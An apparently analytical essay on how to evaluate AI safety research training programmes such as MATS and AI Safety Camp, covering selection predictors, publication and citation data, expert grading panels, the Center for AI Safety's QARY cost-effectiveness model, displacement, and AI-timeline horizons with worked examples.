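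Ratings are also hard to compare between cohorts. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports that the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the sixth to ninth cohorts. Meanwhile, MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment headed *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Tougher competition may not have produced better fellows, but mentors may also compare each fellow with others they have met recently, which would keep the average steady even if fellows improved.

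People also disagree about what counts as better. The commenter bet that the average fellow now spends much more time on machine-learning experiments, relative to reading about AI safety strategy, than fellows did three years earlier. The commenter thought this was good, but acknowledged that the person they were answering did not. Someone who values strategic thinking could see the same change as a decline.

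MATS also asks reviewers to grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. If these grades and mentors' ratings both reflected research ability, they should agree. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between them of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The grades were no better at predicting who would publish, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.08, although the latest cohort had barely had time to publish. The grades are therefore a poor substitute for later results.

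### How well early judgements predict later ones

The headline finding from the MATS data is that application features, such as education, coding score and publication record, explain at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings. That maximum is too low, because the detailed results in *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* are 8%, 34% and 26% for three cohorts.

The true figures are probably lower than the detailed results suggest. Each cohort provided only 55 to 67 people, and the later two analyses used at least seven features. With so few people, that many random features would explain 11 to 13% of the variation on average. Most of what determines a mentor's rating is therefore either absent from the application or noise in the rating.

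CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, was particularly poor at predicting mentors' ratings of fellows. If you pick one applicant who passed the mentors' bar and one who did not, the one who passed has the higher CodeSignal score 70 to 78% of the time. But among applicants who became fellows, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 between scores and mentors' ratings. It recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

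That may be sensible, but the comparison includes only people MATS admitted, and a test can help reject weak applicants without ranking the strong ones. Among professional basketball players, height does little to distinguish the best, because nearly all of them are tall. Selection can even create a negative correlation. In two of the three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to receive lower marks for commitment to the mission (correlations of −0.29 and −0.33). If MATS admits people who are either excellent programmers or deeply committed, the excellent programmers among its fellows will tend to be less committed, even if the two traits are unrelated among applicants.

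Organisers of a fellowship at Yale's effective altruism group had the same difficulty. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive* reports that after two years they had no evidence that interview scores predicted how engaged fellows would become. A reader pointed out that the scores might still predict engagement across all applicants, including those the group had rejected. The group then admitted everyone it interviewed one autumn, which would let it test the scores on people it would otherwise have rejected.

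Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) includes a small test of first impressions. An anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed at the time, then rated how promising they seemed now, often after looking up their work. The average change was 0.05 on a 10-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37. Most ratings were between 5 and 8, so a typical change was large compared with the differences between people.

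The two people who now looked most promising had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Those with the highest early ratings mostly stayed level or fell slightly, and those with low ones tended to rise. Noisy ratings produce this pattern because an extreme first rating is usually partly a mistake, though some people also really improved or got worse. The researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, and hindsight bias would tend to pull them towards the later ones, so the original impressions may have been even less accurate than the reconstructed ratings.

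Chan also describes Beth Barnes, who thinks she probably missed the usual standard on the coding test for MLAB, Redwood Research's bootcamp. Managers had twice chosen not to continue working with Barnes. She later ran the evaluations project that became METR. Chan collected stories from people who succeeded after discouraging signs, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens, but they show how badly an assessor could misjudge a bootcamp by relying on test scores.

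As a manager, Barnes found even long work trials hard to interpret. She usually wanted to know how fast someone would improve, but their performance seemed to depend heavily on whether they worked in the office and how much attention she had given them. The quality of a mentor's supervision similarly affects the rating they give a fellow.

### Publications, jobs and citations

A first publication is easy to check and more concrete than a rating. But publishing takes time, and counting papers misses engineering, management, confidential research and most policy advice. Counting also rewards people who split their results into several papers. The count can also reflect whom a programme admitted, since people who have published before are likely to publish again. In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records were the strongest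 predictor of publishing after MATS in the two cohorts with such scores.

A first job shows that an employer thought someone was worth hiring, usually after a few interviews and a work test. It is another early judgement, with much the same weaknesses as admission to a fellowship. Chan says a clerical error once led an employer to reject a well-qualified candidate whom it later hired. A job title also doesn't show how good the person's work is. It is more informative to check two or three years later whether the person still works on AI safety, leads projects or supervises others.

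Citations show whether other researchers noticed a paper, but they also depend on how many people work on the subject. A minor paper in a crowded area can attract more citations than an important one on a neglected problem. People also cite work to criticise it. *TastyBench*, a test of whether AI models can recognise good research projects, measures quality by how quickly a paper gathers citations, but says this measure is probably flawed. An assessor can reduce these problems by comparing papers on the same subject from the same year and by reading the most cited ones.

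### Organisations and influence

A new organisation can employ dozens of people, so it may matter more than all of a cohort's papers, yet routine surveys can easily miss it. MATS's first alumni survey gave founding an organisation as one example under an optional question about other impactful outcomes, and only 16 people answered that question. The number of organisations founded is also a poor measure of success, because some close, others take staff from equally useful teams, and the count leaves out alumni who made an existing organisation much better. An assessor should ask whether an organisation is still operating after about three years, and whether anyone outside it uses its work.

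Influence on how companies build AI, or on laws and standards, is closest to the purpose of most AI safety research. An assessor can look for it by starting with a particular change, such as a company's decision to test its models for deception, and tracing what led to it. The engineers or officials who made the change are better sources than an alumnus who hopes to have caused it, because they can explain which research they used and what they would have done without it.

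Much of this influence is confidential, and many people may share the credit. An organisation may cite research that supports a decision it had already made. Adopting a method does not prove that it reduces risk either, since a company could rely on a test that misses the dangerous behaviour.

### The assessment date and recent cohorts

An early assessment mostly measures promise, while a late one may describe a programme whose staff, teaching and applicants have since changed. It is best to assess each cohort twice, for example at 18 months for jobs and publications and again at four or five years for organisations and influence. The assessor should choose both dates in advance and count from the admission decision, because counting from the end of the programme would give fellows who took a year's extension more time than the rejected applicants they are compared with.

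The MATS data show why every cohort needs the same amount of time before it is judged. The table covers people in the alumni publication tracker used for the May 2026 analysis.

| MATS cohort | People tracked | At least one publication | Average citations per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 51 | 65% | 44 |
| Sixth | 75 | 76% | 35 |
| Seventh | 73 | 77% | 16 |
| Eighth | 96 | 59% | 7 |
| Ninth | 87 | 14% | 2 |

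The ninth cohort's 14% is not a sign of failure, because its members had about six months to publish, while the sixth cohort had about two years. The eighth cohort's figure had already risen from the 36% in the alumni survey of late 2025, although only 33 of its members answered that survey.

The assessor can avoid this mistake by estimating the publication rate for each year separately, using everyone who can be followed for that year. Leaving out recent cohorts would also avoid it but would waste information. Suppose 40 of 100 alumni publish in their first year. Of the other 60, 30 finished too recently to have a second year of data, and 12 of the other 30 publish in their second year. The chance of not publishing within two years is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so an estimated 64% publish in that time. Dividing the 52 people who have published so far by 100 would give only 52%.

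The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that recent alumni will publish at the same rate in their second year as earlier alumni did. That could be false if AI tools are speeding up research or if the newest fellows work on slower projects.

### Asking experts to grade the research

Because publication counts and citations leave out much, an assessor may ask a panel of researchers to read and grade alumni's work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well such experts agree. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, had written three proposals for each of 45 questions. Four of the researchers scored each set of three, then discussed the proposals in pairs and could revise their scores.

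Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% overall with members of the other pair afterwards. It reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher was strongly confident after the discussion.

The final test uses 92 comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that experts agree on these 77% of the time, based on scores that often came from different people. In the 50 cases where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures come from fairly clear cases, so a panel grading every paper by a programme's alumni should expect less agreement.

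In the recorded discussions, the researchers disagreed most often (23% of cases) because they had different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21% of cases they weighed importance, practicality and novelty differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can't be relied on to settle what future AI systems will be like.

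#### How many graders a panel needs

If two graders' scores have a correlation of r, the correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of k graders is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For normally distributed scores, 53% agreement corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.1 between two graders. Two panels of four graders would then have a correlation of only 0.31, so replacing the graders would produce a very different ranking. Each panel would need about 20 graders to reach 0.69. If r were 0.4, panels of four would reach 0.73.

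Finished research may be easier to grade than these proposals. One AI system wrote all of them, and several rounds of filtering removed the weaker ones, so they were probably closer to each other in quality than the work of a programme's alumni. Finished papers also have results, which should settle some arguments about whether a method works. To choose a panel size, an assessor can have several people grade the same 20 papers and calculate r before paying for the rest of the grading.

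The panel should grade papers by both alumni and near-miss applicants, with the names removed and the papers in random order. Each grader should score a paper alone, say how confident they are, and revise the score after discussion only if they want to. Graders should mostly read papers in their own specialism, as Baig and colleagues recommend. High agreement doesn't prove that a panel is right. The TASTE researchers came from MATS and Constellation, and people who work in the same offices may share mistaken ideas about which research is useful.

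AI models would be cheaper graders, but in August 2026 they did worse than people on TASTE. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The result may not apply to every kind of research judgement. *TasteVal* (2026), another test published two months later, compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts. An assessor who uses AI graders should test them on papers that a human panel has already graded.

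### An early review of grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) was one of the first attempts to grade results in the field. Sempere reviewed grants at least two years after the fund made them. The grants went to individuals and small projects, not all of them in AI safety. Sempere searched briefly online for each recipient and graded the result against what the fund could have expected.

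| Grade | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a possible conflict of interest. Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere described the success rate as 30 to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, but thought it might be right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few large successes.

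The six grants with very little information received more money than any other group. Sempere was at first inclined to count them as failures, but followed up on some of the grants and found work that was unpublished or hard to find. If all six succeeded, the success rate would be 74% instead of 48%. Alumni of a training programme who seem to have produced nothing may similarly be doing confidential work, so an assessor should contact them before giving them a low grade.

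Like GiveWell's lookbacks, these grades test a funder's forecasts but don't measure how much good a grant did. A modest project that slightly exceeds low expectations gets a higher grade than an ambitious one that falls slightly short. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received a $39,000 grant, which got the top grade. His average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere acknowledged that it mattered more whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, or changed society in some other way.

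Sempere graded the grants alone and did not compare them with rejected applications. Most of the individual assessments stayed private because some grades might be wrong, and a public failing grade could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk. An assessor of a fellowship can likewise publish the totals and the method but show individual grades only to the organisers. A second grader would also help, because experts often disagree.

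### When a research direction gains or loses support

Research can lose value years after it is finished, as happened when Redwood turned away from the kind of interpretability that REMIX had taught. In the replies to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025), Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and used to work at GiveWell, pointed out that research such as mechanistic interpretability can come in and out of fashion within a few years, and that an organisation working with one political party can become much less useful after an election. Estimates of value in AI safety therefore go out of date faster than those in global health.

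Research can lose support even when it was done well. If researchers showed that a method fails, earlier papers that relied on it are worth less, but the paper that exposed the failure may have saved others years of work. If funders moved to a more urgent problem, the earlier papers are as sound as before, but fewer people will build on them. When support grows, more people will use the existing work, but one more researcher in a crowded area may add little.

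Programmes also respond to changing research tastes. After its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS planned to reduce its heavy focus on interpretability and support more governance mentors. An assessor who grades old cohorts by current tastes may therefore conclude that selection or teaching has improved, when only the choice of subjects has changed.

In the replies to Trazzi, the MATS mentor Neel Nanda suggested giving separate estimates for different worldviews. Suppose a fellowship adds 10 years of interpretability research, 6 of research on AI control and 4 of governance work, and the alternative would have added 3, 6 and 8 years respectively. The table shows the value of each option under three views, measured in years of the work that people with that view consider most useful.

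| View | A year of interpretability | A year of control | A year of governance | Fellowship | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability helps most | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.0 | 8.6 |
| Control helps most | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Governance helps most | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 6.8 | 10.1 |

If each view is equally likely to be right, the fellowship is better by 10.3 to 9.8. If the chance that interpretability helps most falls to 20%, with the rest divided equally, the alternative is better by 10.0 to 9.5. The fellowship is better only when that chance is above about 27%. Publishing the whole table, rather than only an average, shows readers how much the result depends on these probabilities and lets them apply their own. The average also assumes that a year of the most useful work would be equally valuable whichever view is right.

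### Alumni who make AI more dangerous

Some alumni may do harm, most obviously by helping to make AI more capable before anyone knows how to make it safe. A commenter on MATS's report on its winter 2023–24 cohort suggested that the programme might be adapting slowly to growing interest in policy, which could leave it with fellows who disproportionately want to join the companies building the most powerful models. Knowing where alumni work isn't enough to tell whether they are doing harm, because one alumnus at such a company may test models for dangerous behaviour while another makes them better at writing code. Some work improves both safety and capability, since a model that follows instructions more reliably may be safer and easier to sell.

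The assessor can ask two people to classify each alumnus's main work as safety, capabilities, both or unclear, and report how often they disagree. The next step is to estimate what each alumnus would have done without the programme. Some would have gone into the technology industry anyway, so the programme may not have caused their capabilities work. If it drew others away from the industry and into safety work, it deserves credit for preventing any harm they would have done. The harm from an alumnus's capabilities work is also smaller if the AI company would otherwise have hired someone equally able.

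People disagree about how much harm a year of capabilities work does, so it is more useful to calculate how harmful that work would have to be to change the verdict. Suppose that, after all these corrections, a fellowship adds 40 years of safety research and 6 years of capabilities work, while its alternative would have added 25 years of safety research and no capabilities work. If each year of capabilities work cancels out h years of safety research, the fellowship is worth 40 − 6h years of safety research. It is better than the alternative if h is less than 2.5, and does more harm than good if h is more than about 6.7.

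## Calculating the whole comparison

An assessor who has figures for costs, converts, time saved, displacement and quality still has to combine them and compare the total with the alternative. The most explicit published attempt to do this for AI safety programmes is a model that the Center for AI Safety released in July 2023, along with its code. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs, so that assessors can compare programmes as different as a prize competition and a summer course.

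### Quality-adjusted research years

One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, or 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by an average machine learning research scientist. The scientist works this year, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less. The Center for AI Safety counted an hour of a professor's time as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or doctoral student's time as a tenth of a scientist's hour. It considered research on trojans, hidden faults that someone plants in a model, ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

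The number of QARYs each participant produces is

s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt

In this formula, s is the weight for the type of researcher and a is the researcher's ability. The integral covers the 60 years after the programme starts. In each year, h is the share of a full-time job spent on research, r is the relevance of the subject, p is productivity compared with the person's peak, d is the discount for later work, and k is the probability that the person still works in AI. The programme's benefit is the total for all participants minus the total they would have produced without it.

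*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, one of the posts that explain the model, starts with an example. A programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, who each have a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They graduate in two years and then work for 58 years. The programme leads them to study adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. It therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 in total, which is 58 per $1 million.

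That example leaves out the discount. In the full model, research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, so a year of work eight years from now is worth a sixth of a year now. The Center for AI Safety's main reason was that new research subjects often grow exponentially at first, so one more person matters more in a field of three than in a field of 300. It thought even 30% was plausible. Others believe the most useful safety research will need more advanced AI models, in which case later work could be worth more than work done now. Applying the 20% discount to the simple example would reduce its 58 QARYs per $1 million to about 3, because most of the work is decades away.

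### The published results

The table gives the model's estimates, from least to most cost-effective. The two baselines pay a researcher directly to work on trojans.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for secondary-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Baseline: a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
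| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Hypothetical cheaper workshop | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Hypothetical prize for work on making AI averse to power | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
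| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social appears to be about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. The Center for AI Safety didn't conclude that it should give up workshops and prizes, because extra money is much harder to spend usefully on socials.

The estimate for the social is also open to doubt. The social had roughly 300 attendees, so the estimate implies that one event led each of them to produce an extra half a QARY. One reader traced this to an assumption that the social raised the average relevance of attendees' research by about 25%, from 0.206 to 0.257. The Center for AI Safety had asked people with experience of such events what attendees would work on with and without them, then applied its own weights for relevance. It said it would rather survey participants before and after. The Australian conference study described earlier did that and found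 no convincing effect after six months, although the study was small and measured different things.

The discount rate matters most when comparing students with professionals. The higher the rate, the more the comparison favours workshops for working researchers over programmes for students, whose research comes later. The rate also changes the ranking among the student programmes. The student group ranks first at very high rates, because some of its members are already doctoral students, and joint last at very low ones.

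### Replacing forecasts with results

The Center for AI Safety valued every programme as if it had not yet run. It treated the cost and the number of participants as uncertain, even for past events, but often based its best guesses on how recent events had gone. The results are therefore closer to forecasts for another run than to evaluations of past runs. They also aren't quite ex-ante values for the original decisions, since the organisers didn't have that experience when they decided to run the programmes.

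An ex-post version could keep the formula and replace most of the inputs.

| Input | In the 2023 model | In an ex-post version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A target budget with a range around it | Money and staff time the programme used |
| Participants | The number the budget should support | The number who started |
| Careers | Estimated chances of getting a doctorate and a research job | Jobs so far, plus a forecast for later years |
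| Ability | Averages of about 0.9 to 1.5 for student programmes | Grades for the research people have done |
| Relevance | Guesses about future subjects | Subjects people chose, weighted by current views |
| Staying in AI | An assumed curve over 60 years | The share still there, plus a forecast |
| The same careers without the programme | Guesses by practitioners and staff | A near-miss comparison |

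Replacing the ability figures could change the result most. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says it might be reasonable to rate researchers' abilities several orders of magnitude apart after seeing their publications, but not to be nearly so confident beforehand. Suppose ten alumni each had an expected ability of 1. Years later, nine turn out to be at 0.5 and the tenth at 30. Together they produce 34.5 QARYs a year instead of the expected 10, and the tenth accounts for 87% of the total. Whether the programme was worth running then depends mostly on what that person would have done without it.

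### Criticisms of the baselines

Readers were puzzled that paying one scientist for one year could produce 84 years of research. The Center for AI Safety had assumed that the scientist was ten times as able as the average and switched from irrelevant work to research on trojans. Together these assumptions give 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs, which the discount and a small adjustment for productivity reduce to 84. The doctoral student works for five years but is about half as productive as at their peak, and each hour counts for a tenth of a scientist's. With an average discount of about half, a rough estimate is 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 12.5, and the exact figure is 8.7.

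Another reader searched the published code, found that every ability setting was equal to one, and asked where the factor of ten came from. If the baseline scientist were of average ability, the figure for funding the scientist directly would fall from 170 to about 17 QARYs per $1 million. The summer course would then be slightly better than direct funding instead of much worse, and only the Atlas Fellowship would still do worse.

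The baselines are less generous in another way, because the calculation counts their benefits only while the funding lasts but counts the programmes' effects for the rest of people's careers. A year's grant can also have lasting effects, such as persuading someone to stay in the field.

The weights for relevance affect the result even more. According to the post, two plausible views of which research matters could lead to estimates of a programme's benefit that differ by a factor of a thousand. Large changes to labour costs, other fixed costs or participants' job prospects each changed cost-effectiveness by less than a factor of about three. A more careful estimate of costs would therefore do little to settle a disagreement between people who value different research.

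A reader who liked the approach asked which inputs came from evidence and which from the Center for AI Safety's own views. According to the post, most assumptions were second-hand guesses made after brief thought, which staff later adjusted for consistency. The Atlas Fellowship's organisers were too busy to help, so the Center for AI Safety leaned towards optimistic assumptions about the fellowship where it was very unsure, but the fellowship still came last. The model assigns no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, so it can't fairly compare a research fellowship with one that trains people for government.

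### AI Safety Camp's figure falls from 333 to 75

A reader of Holton and Yagudin's assessment asked how AI Safety Camp compared with the programmes in the 2023 model. Sam Holton, who hadn't seen the model before, made a quick calculation. If each new researcher cost $30,000 and did ten QARYs of work after discounting, the camp would produce 333 QARYs per $1 million. The figure for MLSS was only 19, though Holton thought the two were similar.

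Joel Becker objected that ten discounted years were impossible. At 20% a year, even someone who worked forever would produce only 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 discounted years. The model would also give much less weight to alumni who became engineers. Holton then corrected the estimate, valuing ten years of work at about 4.5 years after discounting. If half the alumni become scientists and the others count for nothing, the result is 333 × 0.45 × 0.5, or about 75. Holton added that if new researchers took three years to enter the field, the figure would halve again.

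With a figure of 75, the camp now appears to be about four times as cost-effective as MLSS and half as cost-effective as the student group. But that figure assumes a new researcher costs $30,000, and Arb's estimates ranged from $6,000 to $60,000, which would give figures from 375 to 38. It also assumes that alumni work on subjects as relevant as adversarial robustness. If their subjects were ten times as relevant, the figure would be 750. The camp's figure is therefore too uncertain to rank it against programmes that the Center for AI Safety assessed with different assumptions.

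### An invented fellowship

Comparing a programme with one specific alternative is easier, because many of the weights apply to both sides and cancel out. Suppose a fellowship cost $2.0 million and had 40 participants. At the follow-up, 30 of them (75%) work in AI safety, compared with 55% of the near-misses, which would be 22 people out of 40. The fellowship therefore converted eight people. It also accelerated the other 22 by an average of four months, according to a comparison of start dates.

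The assessor expects human safety research to stay useful for five more years and discounts each year by 20%. Five years of work by one convert is then worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.36 years today. The four months gained come at the start, so they need no discount. If others would have done half of all this work anyway, the fellowship adds

(8 × 3.36 + 22 × 0.33) × 0.5 = 17.1 research years

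The funder's alternative was to pay established researchers $150,000 each for a year. The $2.0 million would have paid for 13.3 of them, but other funders would have supported 30% anyway, which leaves 9.3 additional years. The fellowship also used 0.6 of a year of mentors' time, about 30 hours for each participant. The assessor values a mentor's time at three times that of an ordinary researcher, so the mentors would have produced another 1.8. The alternative would have added

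13.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 3 = 11.1 research years

The fellowship did better if a year of its alumni's work is worth at least 11.1 / 17.1 = 0.65 of a year of an established researcher's. The assessor can use the quality grades to estimate this ratio. If the ratio is 0.8, the fellowship did better by about 2.6 years of established researchers' work. If it is 0.5, the fellowship did worse by about the same amount.

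We can use the same sum to judge the original decision. Suppose the funder had reasonably expected 12 converts, 18 people accelerated by four months, and ten years of useful research, with alumni half as productive as established researchers. The fellowship's expected value was then 14.9, compared with 11.1 for the alternative, so the funder was right to choose it. If the alumni did turn out to be half as productive, but the other inputs matched the main example, the ex-post value is only 8.6, and the alternative would have been better.

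### Changing one input at a time

The table changes one input and keeps the others the same. The break-even is the lowest value that a year of alumni's work can have, relative to a year of an established researcher's work, for the fellowship to do as well as the alternative.

| Change | Fellowship adds | Alternative adds | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 11.1 | 0.65 |
| No displacement | 34.2 | 11.1 | 0.33 |
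| 75% displacement | 8.6 | 11.1 | 1.30 |
| Two-year horizon | 10.9 | 11.1 | 1.02 |
| Ten-year horizon | 21.5 | 11.1 | 0.52 |
| No discount | 23.7 | 11.1 | 0.47 |
| Four converts and 26 accelerated | 11.1 | 11.1 | 1.01 |
| No time saved for the other 22 | 13.4 | 11.1 | 0.83 |
| Established researchers cost $80,000 | 17.1 | 19.3 | 1.13 |
| No other funder would have paid them | 17.1 | 15.1 | 0.88 |
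| Mentors' time worth ten times as much | 17.1 | 15.3 | 0.90 |

Displacement has the largest effect on the result, but it is one of the inputs with the least published evidence. At 75% displacement, alumni would have to be 30% better than established researchers for the programme to have been worth running, which is unlikely for people at the start of their careers. With no displacement, they could be a third as good. A few honest answers from employers about their second-choice candidates would therefore improve this assessment more than a precise valuation of mentors' time.

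The number of converts is uncertain. If the 55% comes from 40 near-misses, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about zero to 40 percentage points, or from no converts to 16. The break-even is 2.23 with no converts and 0.38 with 16. Pooling several cohorts would narrow this range, but we can't tell from a single cohort of 40 whether the fellowship beat its alternative, even if every other input is right.

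Several inputs can be wrong at once. With 75% displacement and a two-year horizon, the break-even rises to 2.05, so the fellowship would almost certainly have been a mistake. With no displacement and a ten-year horizon, it falls to 0.26, and the fellowship would clearly have been better. An assessor should publish some of these combinations or, as the Center for AI Safety's code does, repeat the calculation thousands of times, drawing each input from a range.

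The example leaves out alumni's future salaries, which is fair only if the money wouldn't otherwise have gone to AI safety. If safety donors pay the salaries, every additional year of alumni's work uses $150,000 that could have added 0.7 years of work elsewhere. This adds 12.0 years to the alternative and raises the break-even from 0.65 to 1.35. If donors pay half the salaries, the break-even is 1.00. An assessor should therefore find out who employs the alumni as well as whether they have jobs.

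### When AI might replace human researchers

The horizon in the example is the time until human safety research stops adding much, most obviously because AI does it better. Forecasters disagree widely about when that will happen. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By its definition, this is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

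The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist before 2100, and thought that if it did, it would probably arrive by 2050. Under the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance that it would arrive by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 2047.

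The two groups were predicting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an affordable AI system that outperforms a highly skilled professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. AI could take over safety research years before it could do every other office job. The institute also ran its survey in April and May 2026, before METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because of help from AI. That estimate was the main reason for the AI Futures Project's new forecast. The AI Futures Project's milestone is more relevant to assessing a research fellowship, but a single group's forecast is a weak basis for a verdict.

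For a fellowship that ends in December 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecast implies a horizon of about a year. The invented fellowship would then add 7.7 research years, and its break-even would be 1.45. If the horizon extended to 2039, the break-even would be 0.49. With no horizon at all, it would be 0.47, because discounting removes most of the value of later work. An assessor therefore needs to know whether AI is likely to replace researchers within about five years, but whether this happens in 2040 or 2060 barely changes the result.

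An assessor who is unsure of the horizon should average the research years across the possible horizons, not the break-evens. If horizons of one year and ten years are equally likely, and the fellowship adds 7.7 research years under the first and 21.5 under the second, the average is 14.6 and the break-even is 0.76. Averaging the two break-evens would give 0.98 and make the fellowship look much worse. The assessor should also check that the discount doesn't already include the chance that AI will replace researchers, because using a short horizon as well would count that risk twice.

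#### Whether the value stops at the horizon

The calculation assumes that human research becomes worthless at the horizon, but its value probably falls more gradually. Unfinished work may still help AI systems choose what to study. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could give a capable AI even a very incomplete research plan to continue, and that without such plans they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. This is a reason to give alumni some credit for developing new approaches, even if they run out of time to finish them.

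People may also have to check what AI produces. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that much alignment research has no clear test of success, and warns that AI systems' mistakes may be the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice. Different systems may also make the same errors because they have similar training. But Anthropic has already used AI agents to reduce well-measured problems such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with users). Alumni who can only run experiments of that kind could therefore become less useful well before those who can tell whether an argument for an AI system's safety is sound.

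To allow for this, the assessor can reduce the value of later work instead of setting it to zero. If the horizon is two years but converts' work keeps a fifth of its value for the next three years, the invented fellowship's break-even falls from 1.02 to 0.92. That is enough to change the verdict if the alumni are nearly as productive as established researchers.

#### Old decisions and new forecasts

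Forecasts can also change quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group thought 2027 likely. A funder who approved a fellowship in August using a horizon of three or four years had good reason to do so. An assessor should judge that decision by the old horizon, but use the new one to judge the fellowship's results or decide whether to fund another cohort.

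The horizon also depends on policy. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow AI development, and a successful pause would give alumni more time to do useful work. If alumni helped bring about that pause, they would also make everyone else's research useful for longer, and a count of their own research years would not include this effect.

### What to publish

A reader who disagrees with an assessor's figure for displacement or the horizon should be able to change it and recalculate the verdict. For the invented fellowship, the assessor would need to publish at least the following.

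| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including unpaid staff time | $2.0 million | Accounts and time records |
| Participants, including dropouts | 40 | Admission records |
| Participants in the field at follow-up | 30 | Public career records |
| Expected number without the fellowship | 22 (95% interval: about 14 to 30) | 40 near-misses |
| Time saved for the others | 4 months each | Start dates of participants and near-misses |
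| Displacement | 50% | Employers' estimates |
| Horizon and yearly discount | 5 years, 20% | Assessor's judgement |
| Cost of an established researcher | $150,000 | Recent grants |
| Researchers others would have funded | 30% | Funders' estimates |
| Mentors' time | 0.6 years, at three times the usual value | Time records and assessor's judgement |

The last column shows which figures the assessor measured, which other people estimated, and which the assessor assumed. Readers had to ask the Center for AI Safety for this information. A range for every uncertain input would also help. The definition of "working in the field" and the date of the follow-up belong next to the results, because changing either could change the number of converts.

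The report should give the quality grades separately from the research years. If it publishes only a total in QARYs, a reader who thinks the graders overrated interpretability, for example, can't remove the graders' weights. The report should also include the funder's original forecast, so that readers can calculate the ex-ante value, and say who pays the alumni's salaries.

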